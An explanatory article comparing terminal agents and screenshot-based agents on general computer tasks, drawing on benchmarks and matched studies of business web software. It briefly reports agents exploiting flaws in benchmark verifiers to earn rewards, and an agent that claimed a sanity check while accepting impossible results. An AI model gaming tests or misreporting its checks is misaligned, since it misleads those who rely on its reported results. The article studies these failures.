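# Terminal agents and screenshot-based agents on general computer tasks

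## How terminal agents and screen agents operate a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer for a person, such as filing an expense claim or renaming a folder of photographs. It uses a large language model, which takes in text (and now usually images) and produces text. The model cannot operate a computer by itself, so other software has to give it information about the machine and carry out the actions it specifies. Engineers have built that software in two main ways. A terminal agent, which researchers also call a CLI (command-line interface) agent, issues commands or runs code and reads the text that comes back. A screen agent, or GUI (graphical user interface) agent, receives pictures of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard.

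It is hard to tell whether terminal agents or screen agents do better on ordinary work, partly because studies have rarely given both the same tasks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier evaluations for mixing up the choice of interface with differences in tasks, starting states, checks and permitted actions. Interpreting any of these results requires knowing what the agents could see and do.

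### The loop

Both kinds of agent repeat the same cycle of observing the computer, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model returns either a final answer to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for an action, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single job can take hundreds of rounds, and the prompt grows with each one.

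A terminal agent observes whatever its command printed, such as the contents of a file, a table of records or an error message. It often also receives an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded.

A screen agent observes the computer through images. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models' screen tools, describes the process. The model requests a screenshot, then replies with an action such as a left click at [512, 742], measured in pixels from the top left corner. The surrounding software moves the real mouse there and clicks. Claude has 17 such actions, including dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming. Zooming helps with small text, which is often illegible after software shrinks a screenshot to fit the model's limits. A click usually returns only "OK", so the model relies on the next screenshot to show what the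 click did. To save time, the model can send a short batch of actions, such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot, which the software runs in order until one fails.

Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to inspect a screenshot after every step. Agents that read text output can also fail to check their work properly. The launch post for Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for terminal agents, describes an agent that had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum. The agent looked for them in the wrong units, announced a sanity check and then accepted peaks with negative heights.

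### From pure text to pure pixels

Most real agents sit somewhere between the two extremes, and many use several interfaces at once.

A terminal agent works through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The terminal itself is only the layer through which text goes in and out. From a shell, an agent can edit files, run programs and send requests to an API, a set of requests through which one program can read or change data in another without using its screen. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. With the right address and permission, an agent can do this with one API request, whereas a screen agent has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and press the button.

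An MCP tool is a ready-made operation that a model can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. Bolin gives the example of a weather tool, for which the model supplies a latitude and a longitude. The model need not know how the tool carries out the request, but it can only do what somebody has built a tool for. Tool sets vary widely. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) used existing sets in its experiments. The one for ServiceNow, a platform for office and IT requests, had 83 tools, while the one for ERPNext, a program for accounts and stock, had seven general tools that work on any type of record.

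A skill layer is a similar set of prepared commands for a single application, such as commands to fill a spreadsheet cell or export the sheet. Zhou and colleagues' terminal agents work through such layers. Shell commands, MCP tools and skill layers are all text, but they give the model very different amounts of freedom. If an agent fails because nobody wrote the command it needed, that failure is little evidence of how an agent with an open shell would perform.

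Some programs can also run in headless mode, without showing their windows. Zhang and colleagues imagine an accounting program in which users normally click through several dialog boxes to produce a report. A headless version could produce the report from a single instruction with a start date and an end date. A headless browser loads web pages as usual but shows no window. A script can read the text, fill in forms and press buttons, and the browser can still take screenshots.

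A script can find the button it needs to press through the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen. Developers originally made these descriptions for the screen readers that blind people use. Cloudflare (2026), a web infrastructure company, lists the tree's contents as "roles, names, states, values, and hierarchy". In Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, a line of the tree might be `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, and the agent clicks `e12` without knowing where the button is on the page. This reference keeps working when the layout shifts, whereas pixel coordinates may not. According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for Claude's browser controls, the tree has gaps for interfaces drawn on a canvas (a blank area that a web page paints itself), video, remote desktops and some embedded frames. The model has to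 use screenshots and coordinates for these.

A browser agent controls a browser through software commands, which places it between terminal agents and screen agents. Many of the "web agents" in the literature are browser agents, because they read the structure of the page as well as pictures of it. The web agent of Bechard and colleagues has 21 tools, including accessibility-tree snapshots, screenshots and a way to run JavaScript in the page. Zhang and colleagues count accessibility trees among the normal inputs of a GUI agent. A study that compares a terminal agent with this kind of web agent has not tested an agent that works from pictures alone.

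A screen agent in the strict sense takes screenshots as input and returns mouse and keyboard actions. It can work with any program that shows a window, even if the program's developers never considered automation.

Two kinds of agent are hard to classify as either terminal or screen agents. The first is the hybrid agent, which can take both kinds of action. Hybrids are common; Anthropic's introductory example for its screen tools, for instance, also gives Claude a shell and a text editor. The second is an agent that writes code to move the mouse. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that click and type at screenshot coordinates, so that one script can hold several actions or a loop. These actions are written as text, but they still depend on the screenshot. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a terminal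 agent if commands are its main means of progress, if their output shapes what it does next, and if removing the terminal would materially change how it works. By that rule, an agent whose scripts only click is a screen agent.

### One task done both ways

Suppose a user asks for a list of every unpaid invoice over $1,000 in a web accounting program. The program and the counts in this example are invented. The program holds 120 unpaid invoices, shows 25 to a page, and can filter them by status but not by amount. It has an API, and the user has left an access key in a notes file.

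| Stage | Screen agent | Actions | Terminal agent | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the invoices | Open the browser and a bookmark, then two menus | 4 | Read the notes file, fetch the API's documentation, request one invoice, correct the address and try again | 4 |
| Pick out the unpaid ones | Open the filter, tick "Unpaid", apply | 3 | List the status codes in use | 1 |
| Read them | Two scrolls and two zooms on each of five pages, four clicks on "Next" | 24 | Request the first 100 records, write a script for the rest, run it | 3 |
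| Settle the part-paid ones | Open six invoices and go back each time | 12 | Nothing to do: each record holds the amount due | 0 |
| Write the list | Open an editor, type the list, save it under a name | 6 | Filter the records and save the result | 1 |
| Check it | Zoom in on the finished list | 1 | Print the file | 1 |
| **Total (illustrative)** | | **50** | | **10** |

The screen count excludes the screenshots taken after most actions. The two columns also measure different things, since a command may contain a whole program and a screen agent can send several clicks in one batch. The setting also favours the terminal agent. The screen agent might finish in fifteen actions if there were an "Export" button or a filter for amounts, and the terminal agent would have to script a browser if there were no API.

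The two agents can also miss different information. The screen agent sees the page as its designers intended, including a yellow note beside one customer that reads "in dispute, do not chase". But it has to read each figure from an image and sees only the rows on display, so if it fails to scroll, it misses invoices without any warning. The terminal agent receives exact amounts and can count its records, but the yellow note may not be in the data. It also has to discover that the "Unpaid" filter on the screen covers three status codes in the database: unpaid, part-paid and overdue. If it had queried only the first, its list would have looked plausible but omitted the part-paid and overdue invoices.

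Bechard and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which three agents had to order an iPad Pro through ServiceNow. The agent with MCP tools found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. The web agent reached the right page but could not navigate its embedded frames and never completed the order. The terminal agent garbled the quotation marks in its request and tried addresses that did not exist, but the error messages came back as text and it eventually completed the order. This is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

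### How researchers score a task

Most of these tests rely on a verifier, a program that checks whether the final state of the computer meets the task's requirements, and generally not how the agent reached that state. For the invoices, the verifier would compare the saved file with the correct list. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as having four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system that starts in the same state for every agent), a set of automatic tests and a reference solution that shows one valid way to complete the task.

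If an agent must list nine invoices and finds only eight, its result depends on the scoring rule. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, so this attempt counts as a failure. A partial score is the average share of checks or points earned, so the attempt might earn eight ninths. The two measures can differ greatly on long tasks. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quotes the published result of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test made of long desktop tasks, as 47.5% by partial score and 13.9% by full completion. WeaveBench, which mixes screen and command-line work, uses an AI judge to score each task and counts a score of 0.80 or higher as a pass.

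Agents can sometimes earn a task's reward by exploiting flaws in the verifier that scores it. Bin and colleagues cite an audit of five benchmarks for terminal agents which found that this was possible for 16% of the tasks. Success rates on such benchmarks may therefore be somewhat too high, especially for agents that are good at finding shortcuts.

A matched comparison gives both kinds of agent the same tasks, starting states and verifiers. Zhou and colleagues did this for 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. They restricted each agent to its own kind of action and counted a task as passed only if the agent fully completed it. This design rules out one explanation for a difference in scores, that one kind of agent had easier tasks.

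### Why the harness matters

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex, for example, replaces it with a shorter version. Another harness might cut off long outputs, or attach a screenshot to every step whether or not the model needs it.

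The choice of harness can change the result considerably. Lu and colleagues built a small harness, CUAWright, in which every action is a terminal command and the model gets a screenshot only when it requests one. On the 114 tasks of WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% with Codex CLI and 53.5% with CUAWright, using the same reasoning setting and step limit. The comparison comes from the team that built CUAWright, but the gap is large enough that no score should be read as a property of the model alone.

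Bin and colleagues tested the same thing on programming tasks. They ran three harnesses with two models, the Flash and Pro variants of DeepSeek-V4. On one benchmark of 80 tasks, the choice of harness changed the success rate by up to 21 percentage points. Across both of their benchmarks, the choice of model changed it by at most 2.5 points. The two models are closely related and each task was run only once, so this does not show that harnesses matter more than models in general. But if a study gives its terminal agent a good harness and its screen agent a poor one, or the reverse, the difference in their results may come from the harnesses.

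### Where the two kinds came from

By 2023, researchers had prototypes that clicked based on screenshots. Screen agents became a commercial offering in October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, the software developer Simon Willison said the important change was the model's ability to return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do reliably.

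Terminal agents grew out of programming. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025, and Terminal-Bench followed in May with 80 tasks. Terminal-Bench argued that terminals suit language models because the models learned mostly from text, and because a terminal is powerful and easy to isolate from anything valuable. Since some agents worked only with their own company's models, it also introduced a deliberately plain agent, Terminus, which only sends keystrokes to a terminal. The first tasks included data analysis, network configuration and games as well as writing software.

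The agents themselves shifted in the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal agent, and Codex were products for programmers, but an agent that can run any command can also sort receipts or query a sales database, and people began to use them for such tasks. Bechard and colleagues built on this when they tried a coding agent on office work. Benchmarks have been slower to change. Bin and colleagues find that most of those for terminal agents still concentrate on code, though a few newer ones, such as TUA-Bench, cover routine digital chores. Screen agents, meanwhile, have begun to use text as well. When Anthropic made computer use generally available in 2026, it added a browser tool that reads the structure of the page alongside the screenshot, according to its announcement, *Build production agents with computer use*.

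## Arguments from the design of the two interfaces

In the invoice example, the screen agent needed fifty actions, while the terminal agent needed ten commands. Supporters of text and code think such differences are enough to show that terminal agents are better. Supporters of the screen reply that much software can only be used through its graphical interface.

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft compared agents that use APIs with agents that use GUIs, without running experiments. They judged that API agents are generally faster, more reliable, and easier to secure and maintain, because developers keep APIs stable but redesign screens freely. GUI agents can operate almost any program, including features that no API covers, and the user can watch each step and intervene. They therefore recommend APIs where these are stable and well documented, GUIs for old or closed software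 and for visual work, and a mixture where an API covers only part of the job.

The paper's "API agent" chooses from a list of predefined requests and does not write programs. An agent with an open shell has far more freedom but is harder to secure, since it can run any command that its account permits. The paper's conclusions about flexibility and security therefore do not apply to terminal agents in general.

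### The case for text and code

A command can filter, loop or calculate and pass its result to another command, while a click does one thing to whatever is on the screen. A script that renames five files can rename five thousand, but a screen agent's work usually grows with the number of items. When Bechard and colleagues gave an agent both a terminal and a browser, it made 30 to 50 browser calls on the filter menus in filtering tasks and often ran out of turns. Their terminal agent wrote the same filter into a web request in a few calls.

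*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, found the same pattern. Command-line agents led by about 52 percentage points on tasks that involved totalling or ranking many items, and by about 41 points on those that involved filtering by several conditions. The researchers chose these 45 tasks to suit the command line, so the figures show where its advantage is largest, not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

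Another argument for terminal agents is that models learned mostly from text. Terminal-Bench makes this argument, and Bechard and colleagues also give it as a reason to keep agents working in code. One of their experiments offers some support. When they let a terminal agent keep notes on what it learned, it wrote 25 files about ERPNext but only two about GitLab, a platform for software projects whose API is well documented. They infer that the model already knew GitLab's API. If so, the terminal agent's advantage depends on how familiar the model is with the particular interface. Training can also reduce that advantage. The essay *Why I’m Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right control in professional software, rose from 18.9% for early models to 69.6%.

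In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue for command interfaces on the grounds that they make work easy to check. Their system gives existing applications a command interface. They note that many computer tasks produce something a program can read, such as a spreadsheet, a diagram or a video timeline, and reason that if a program can inspect the result, a program can often construct it too. An agent can add shapes to a diagram by command, then read the diagram file to confirm that they are there. It can also list a project's contents, which a screen agent would have to infer from a screenshot. They insist that the check must examine the file the user will open, not just an exit code.

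The argument that terminal agents can easily check their own work is weaker when no file shows whether the goal was met, for example when the user wants a page to look less crowded. The evidence may also be biased in favor of terminal agents. Because verifiers are programs, researchers tend to choose tasks with machine-readable results, and terminal agents can check their work most easily on these tasks.

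Yang and colleagues add that using commands removes irrelevant variation. In the card game *Slay the Spire II*, a player can play the same card through many cursor paths, drags and timings. A model that learns from mouse movements has to learn that these are equivalent, whereas a single `play-card` command covers them all. The game had no such command, so they had to write a bridge that runs inside the game.

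The most general argument draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that general methods that exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human-designed structure. Bechard and colleagues apply this to interfaces. They say a strong model with a shell and an API can work out operations that the designers of a fixed tool set did not foresee. In their tests, one general request tool closed nearly all of the gap between agents with narrow MCP tools and terminal agents.

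That is good evidence for open access over curated tools, but it does little to settle the choice between a shell and a screen, because a screen agent also works with a small, general set of actions and needs nothing made for the particular program. OpenAI has described its screen agent CUA as using a "universal interface" of pixels, mouse and keyboard, whereas an API exists only because a developer designed it for one application. Supporters of either interface can therefore cite the Bitter Lesson in its favor.

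### The case for the screen

Li (2026), in *The Case for GUI Agents*, concedes that coding agents handle roughly 80% of the common, predictable tasks for which APIs exist. He compares giving up on screens for that reason to saying that humans no longer need hands because they can speak. The remaining tasks involve software too old to have an API and websites whose owners keep their data closed. He thinks these tasks include the most valuable work, and he does not expect them to dwindle, because AI makes it easier to build new applications with screens. He also argues on commercial grounds that an agent that relies on APIs depends on the terms set by the companies that own them, while a screen agent can bypass those companies.

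Li is the chief executive of Simular, which sells a screen-operating agent called Sai, and his essay ends with an invitation to download it. He gives no source for the 80% figure or for the claim about valuable work. An obvious objection to his forecast is that coding assistants also make APIs easier to write, as Zhang and colleagues point out. His practical advice is less partisan than his title. He recommends using the terminal where possible and the screen where the task requires it, which is close to what Bechard and colleagues recommend. They disagree mostly about how many tasks require the screen and how important those tasks are.

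*Why I'm Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026* gives an example of that remainder. A company runs its financial system on an internal machine, and employees log in through a remote desktop and open a decades-old program to approve expenses. There is no API or web page to script, so the agent has only a picture of the screen to work from. Access to the screen does not guarantee success, though, and the same essay cites a test of fine adjustments, such as dragging a slider to an exact position, on which the best agents scored 32.8%.

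The screen can also show things that are hard to get from the data. Bechard and colleagues describe tasks that require a figure from a dashboard chart. The terminal agent has to find the underlying records and repeat the calculation, and its answer may differ from the chart because of rounding or display rules. The web agent can read the number directly, but it did no better than the terminal agent on these tasks.

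The web agent did better when an administrator needed to act as another user in ServiceNow, which it could do in two clicks. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and received a success code, but nothing changed because the setting depended on browser cookies. It failed every task of this type. There were only 10 such tasks among the 330 in ServiceNow, but they show that text feedback can wrongly indicate that an action worked.

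A terminal agent may also have to supply the name, identifier and other default settings that a desktop program often fills in when a person clicks "New". Zhou and colleagues found that terminal agents sometimes created the right objects with the wrong identifiers or default values, and sometimes invented plausible rules for how the application behaved.

Finally, a screen guides its user through a task. Menus list the available operations, dialog boxes ask for settings in a workable order, and a greyed-out button shows that something is missing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that someone has to build this structure into either the visible interface or the commands. Good documentation can give a terminal agent similar help, but many desktop programs were written for people who would never need it.

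### Whether small errors add up

Zhang and colleagues argue that GUI agents are less accurate partly because errors compound over many steps. The usual calculation is that if a task has N necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^N.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
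| 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the terminal agent in the invoice example would finish the task about 90% of the time and the screen agent about 61%. The screen agent would need about 99.8% reliability per action to match the terminal agent.

This comparison is based on both agents being equally reliable per step, but there is little reason to expect that. A command with a filter and a loop has more room for mistakes than a click. If each command succeeded only 95% of the time, ten commands would all succeed about as often as fifty clicks at 99% each, and the shorter route would lose its advantage.

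The formula also treats every error as final. If the screen agent instead notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and it completes the fifty steps about 90% of the time, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In its example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. About 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps if the agent never recovers, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step.

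Errors are also not independent, because an agent's earlier mistakes stay in its record and can influence what it does next. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into its history. They also cite an older coding agent based on GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that difference, since they cause both the first failure and the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the influence of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. Based on a manual reading of failed runs, it estimates that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks, but notes that judging individual steps is subjective.

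Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a long task. Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk per minute of human working time fitted results on research-engineering tasks well. He withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis of the data suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that neither reading follows from such data. If agents fail at a steady high rate on some tasks and a steady low rate on others, the average risk appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models carried out either a set number of steps or twice as many. The models were less accurate on the same opening steps in the longer version,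 apparently largely because the prompt contained longer lists. This loss of accuracy is a problem for any agent whose record grows quickly, whether with screenshots or with long command outputs.

Much therefore depends on how often each kind of agent notices and repairs its mistakes. Supporters of text interfaces point out that a failed command usually returns an error message. Bechard and colleagues found similar rates of failed requests in successful and unsuccessful tasks, which suggests that their terminal agent generally recovered from them. But many mistakes produce no message. In tests that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Text also does not guarantee recovery, since *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model using text-based tool calls corrected only 18.74% of its erroneous steps.

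In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 619 failed runs by six models using computers through screenshots to their root causes. Only 19.1% of the failures began with an execution slip such as a misclick. Perception mistakes accounted for 36.1%, wrong decisions about when to stop for 23.5% and planning mistakes for 21.2%. These three kinds of mistake typically went unnoticed for 17 steps. The researchers then restarted each model from points after the mistake in its own failed runs. GPT-5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. The agents could see only their 20 latest screenshots, and none recovered when the mistake lay 25 steps back.

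Those recovery rates are lower than the agents' overall rates would be, because the sample leaves out mistakes that the agents fixed at the time. The agents could also issue some commands, so the test covered more than clicking. Switching to a terminal would remove misclicks and perhaps many errors of perception, but planning and stopping errors, which made up 44.7% of the total, could occur just as easily in text.

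Recovery also depends on the instructions in the harness. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) took successful desktop runs, pushed the agents off course and tested whether they could get back. The agents rarely did so unprompted, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers told them to restore a particular earlier state and gave them a picture of it. The 61% in the calculation is therefore a poor forecast for any real screen agent, which might do better or worse depending on how it handles errors.

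### Each interface can reach the other

A terminal agent can use the mouse. On Linux, it can run xdotool, a command-line program that moves the pointer and clicks. Willison found that the demonstration code for Anthropic's first screen agent used xdotool to carry out the model's clicks. To aim its clicks, a terminal agent would need to see the screen, so the harness would have to pass screenshots to a model that can read images.

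A screen agent can open a terminal window, type a script and read the output from the next screenshot. This is clumsy because long output scrolls out of view, but it lets the agent do most of what it could do with a shell. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for screen agents, need only a terminal. In a further 30%, an agent can use terminal commands and Python scripts instead of working on the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code can solve many OSWorld tasks from the command line. A high OSWorld score is therefore not purely a measure of skill with the screen.

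In principle, an agent can reach either interface from the other, so neither is more limited. In practice, this may be impossible. For example, a server may have no display, and a locked-down remote desktop may offer no terminal.

Zhou and colleagues confined terminal agents to prepared commands. They examined 80 failed terminal runs and found that 93.8% failed mainly because a command was missing or did not work as described. An agent with an open shell might have edited a file directly or clicked a button instead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not estimate what unrestricted agents can do. But terminal agents with an open shell do not always match screen agents. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the terminal agent could use Bash and Python as well as prepared commands. Screen agents still passed more tasks, even though researchers had selected the tasks as possible from a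 command line.

### What each case predicts

If the case for text and code is right, terminal agents should have their largest lead in success rate on tasks that require filtering, counting or combining many records. The lead should widen as the number of records grows, because screenshot-based agents need more clicks while the terminal agent's script stays the same length. Giving terminal agents the commands they lack should also remove most of their failures on desktop software. If the case for the screen is right, terminal agents should still do worse, even with those commands, on tasks that depend on defaults, visual judgement or the state of a browser session.

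Terminal agents should also cost less to run on most tasks, especially long ones, because they take fewer steps than screenshot-based agents and read no images. The exceptions should be tasks that a screenshot-based agent can do in two clicks but that require a terminal agent to search at length for an undocumented API request.

Terminal agents should also fail because of missing commands, wrong identifiers and requests that appear to succeed but change nothing, while screen agents should misread figures, fail to find controls and leave sequences unfinished. If compounding matters as much as its proponents think, screen agents should fall further behind as tasks require more clicks, even when the decisions are no harder. If poor planning causes most failures instead, a better model should help both kinds of agent, and changing the interface should make less difference.

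## Matched comparisons on business web software

Business web software is good for testing these predictions because much of it has both pages for people and an API for programs. Bechard and colleagues gave three agents the same 729 tasks on three such platforms (330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext). A browser agent worked through the web pages, an MCP agent called ready-made tools, and a terminal agent named StarShell ran shell commands, mostly to send requests to the platform's API. The researchers built all three agents with the same software kit and repeated the comparison with four models.

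### The tasks and the agents

In a typical task, the agent must record an IT incident with certain details, order a laptop with particular software, invite someone to a GitLab project, or create a customer and then an invoice for that customer. The researchers adapted the ServiceNow tasks from WorkArena and the GitLab tasks from WebArena, two web-agent benchmarks from other teams. They wrote the ERPNext tasks from scratch.

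They also changed the older tasks. No agent received a link to the relevant page or record, so each had to find it. "Sort the list by priority" became "sort the incident list by priority", because a terminal agent has no open page to show which list the user means. The scores are therefore not comparable with published results on WorkArena or WebArena.

Before each task, the researchers restored the platform to a fixed snapshot. A verifier used API requests or database queries to check the platform's records before and after the agent's work. If the task was to look something up, the verifier read the answer or link in the agent's final message.

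The browser agent read accessibility trees as well as screenshots, and the researchers left its coordinate-based mouse controls off, so it never had to pick a point in an image. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about agents that work from screenshots alone.

### Success rates and cost

| Model | Browser agent | MCP agent | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
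| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The table gives the share of all 729 tasks that each agent completed and the average model cost per task. With three of the four models, the browser and terminal agents had success rates within about a point of each other. The standard error for a success rate near 80% is about 1.5 points, so these are ties. With Gemini, the terminal agent led by 8.6 points.

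The two agents differed much more in cost. The browser agent cost from 2.3 times (with GPT-5.4) to 7.7 times (with Gemini) as much as the terminal agent, because the model had to process large accessibility trees and screenshots. The browser agent was occasionally somewhat more accurate. On ERPNext, Opus completed 81.6% of tasks through the browser at $6.49 each, and 76.8% through the terminal at $0.72 each.

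The results also differed by platform, which the overall figures don't show. On ServiceNow, the terminal agent scored higher with all four models, by 1.2 to 16.4 points, though the researchers regard the small margins with the two Claude models as noise. On GitLab, the browser agent scored higher with all four, by 1.7 to 10.1 points. On ERPNext, each agent scored higher with two of the models.

The GitLab result is a little surprising given earlier work. According to *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026), Song and colleagues found that giving agents API access as well as a browser improved their results on WebArena by over 24%. But those agents could still browse when the API was awkward to use, whereas StarShell could not.

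The terminal agent's advantage in success rate was much larger when Bechard and colleagues repeated the tests with two smaller open-weight models. Gemma-4-31B completed 46.1% of the tasks as a terminal agent and 25.0% as a browser agent, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% and 34.8%, respectively. For these models, writing API requests seems considerably easier than navigating long descriptions of web pages.

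### Which tasks suited which agent

The researchers sorted the tasks into 18 categories and averaged the results over the four main models. They found a statistically significant difference between the browser and terminal agents in seven:

| Category | Tasks | Browser agent | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a user (ServiceNow) | 10 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Social actions (GitLab) | 49 | 81.0% | 71.1% |
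| Reading and listing (GitLab) | 55 | 74.9% | 67.6% |
| Creating records from forms (ServiceNow) | 50 | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| Sorting lists (ServiceNow) | 60 | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Ordering from the catalogue (ServiceNow) | 90 | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Chains of dependent steps (ERPNext) | 25 | 57.0% | 71.0% |

With 18 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance. The difference in reading and listing is the weakest of the seven (p = 0.033). The sorting results also depended on the model. The terminal agent led by 12 to 32 points with three models, but the browser agent led by 22 points with Opus.

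The terminal agent did best when it had to put together a precise set of values. For example, it can create a change request with twelve fields by sending all the values in one request, while a browser agent has to find and fill each field on the page. The 25 ERPNext tasks in the last row are similar, since an agent may need to create one record and then use its identifier in the next.

The GitLab results go against the prediction that terminal agents should have their largest lead on counting tasks. Eighteen of the reading tasks required a number of commits (saved changes to a project), such as how many a user had made on a certain day. GitLab already displays these totals, so the browser agent could read them while the terminal agent had to work them out from the project's history. The prediction assumed that both agents would have to calculate such totals. On ServiceNow, the terminal agent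 completed 76.7% of the filtering tasks and the browser agent 70.0%, a difference that is in the predicted direction but could be due to chance.

The browser agent does better at social actions because following a user or starring a project takes one click, while a terminal agent must first look up the identifier that the API requires.

Bechard and colleagues describe three kinds of task for which using the browser is more direct. The results show this most clearly for impersonation, which depends on browser cookies. The terminal agent could have captured the cookies and sent them with later requests, but no model did this.

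The second kind is reading a figure from a dashboard chart, which the terminal agent has to recalculate from the underlying records. The browser agent completed only 36.2% of these tasks and the terminal agent only 39.1%. The browser agent used about three times as many tokens, the units of text providers use to measure a model's work.

The third kind is work in a drag-and-drop editor. ServiceNow's Flow Designer lets a user build an automated procedure on screen, such as one that looks up an employee's urgent incidents every day and emails him the details. ServiceNow's public API has no way to build such a procedure, so a terminal agent can't do it reliably. The researchers call this the one real gap in what terminal agents can do and say it is uncommon in practice, but they give no figures. None of the 729 tasks involves such an editor.

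They advise starting with the API and opening a browser only for these kinds of tasks. They also built a hybrid agent that could use both, and it beat the other agents with Opus but not with Sonnet.

### Why the MCP agents did worst

The MCP agents completed only 33% to 39% of the tasks, mainly because many tasks required an action for which they had no tool. The researchers used popular open-source tool sets without extending them. The ServiceNow set had 83 tools, but none for ordering from the catalogue, opening a particular page, reading a chart or impersonating a user. Missing tools affected 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. On GitLab, the agents could not star a project or add a member, and on ERPNext they could not delete a record.

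To see how much of the gap came from missing tools, the researchers looked at the 444 tasks of types that all three agents could in principle do. The MCP agents' success rate rose to 52–60%, and they trailed the terminal agents by 15–22 points instead of 35–40. Missing tools therefore accounted for roughly half of the gap.

Much of the rest came from tools that existed but were too narrow. A tool for creating an incident might let the agent set only a few fields, while the API behind it accepts dozens. If the task requires one of the other fields, the agent cannot set it.

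Having more tools did not help the MCP agents. They came closest to the terminal agents on ERPNext, where they had only seven general tools but could combine them in ways the designers had not planned. On ERPNext tasks that only required creating a record, all three agents scored about 64%.

The researchers then ran an experiment to separate the effect of unrestricted API access from the effect of having a terminal. They gave an agent a single tool, `api_call`, which could send any request to the platform. The agent had no shell and could not save files or write scripts.

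| Model | MCP agent | One API tool | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 73.5%, $0.15 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.2%, $0.25 | 78.7%, $1.22 |

The agent with one API tool did as well as the terminal agent at between a fifth and a quarter of the cost. This is probably the study's most important result for comparing interfaces, because it means the terminal itself added nothing measurable to success on these tasks. Success depended on the agent being able to send whatever request it needed. The paper's title, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, is correct, but on this evidence a simpler interface is also enough.

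Bechard and colleagues argue that a terminal would matter more on larger jobs. An agent with a terminal can save a long list of records to a file and filter it there, so the model does not have to read everything. It can update dozens of records in one loop, while the agent with one API tool would need a separate call for each. It can also upload files, which the agent with one API tool could not. These arguments are reasonable, but the 729 tasks hardly test them, since most need only a few requests and involve little data.

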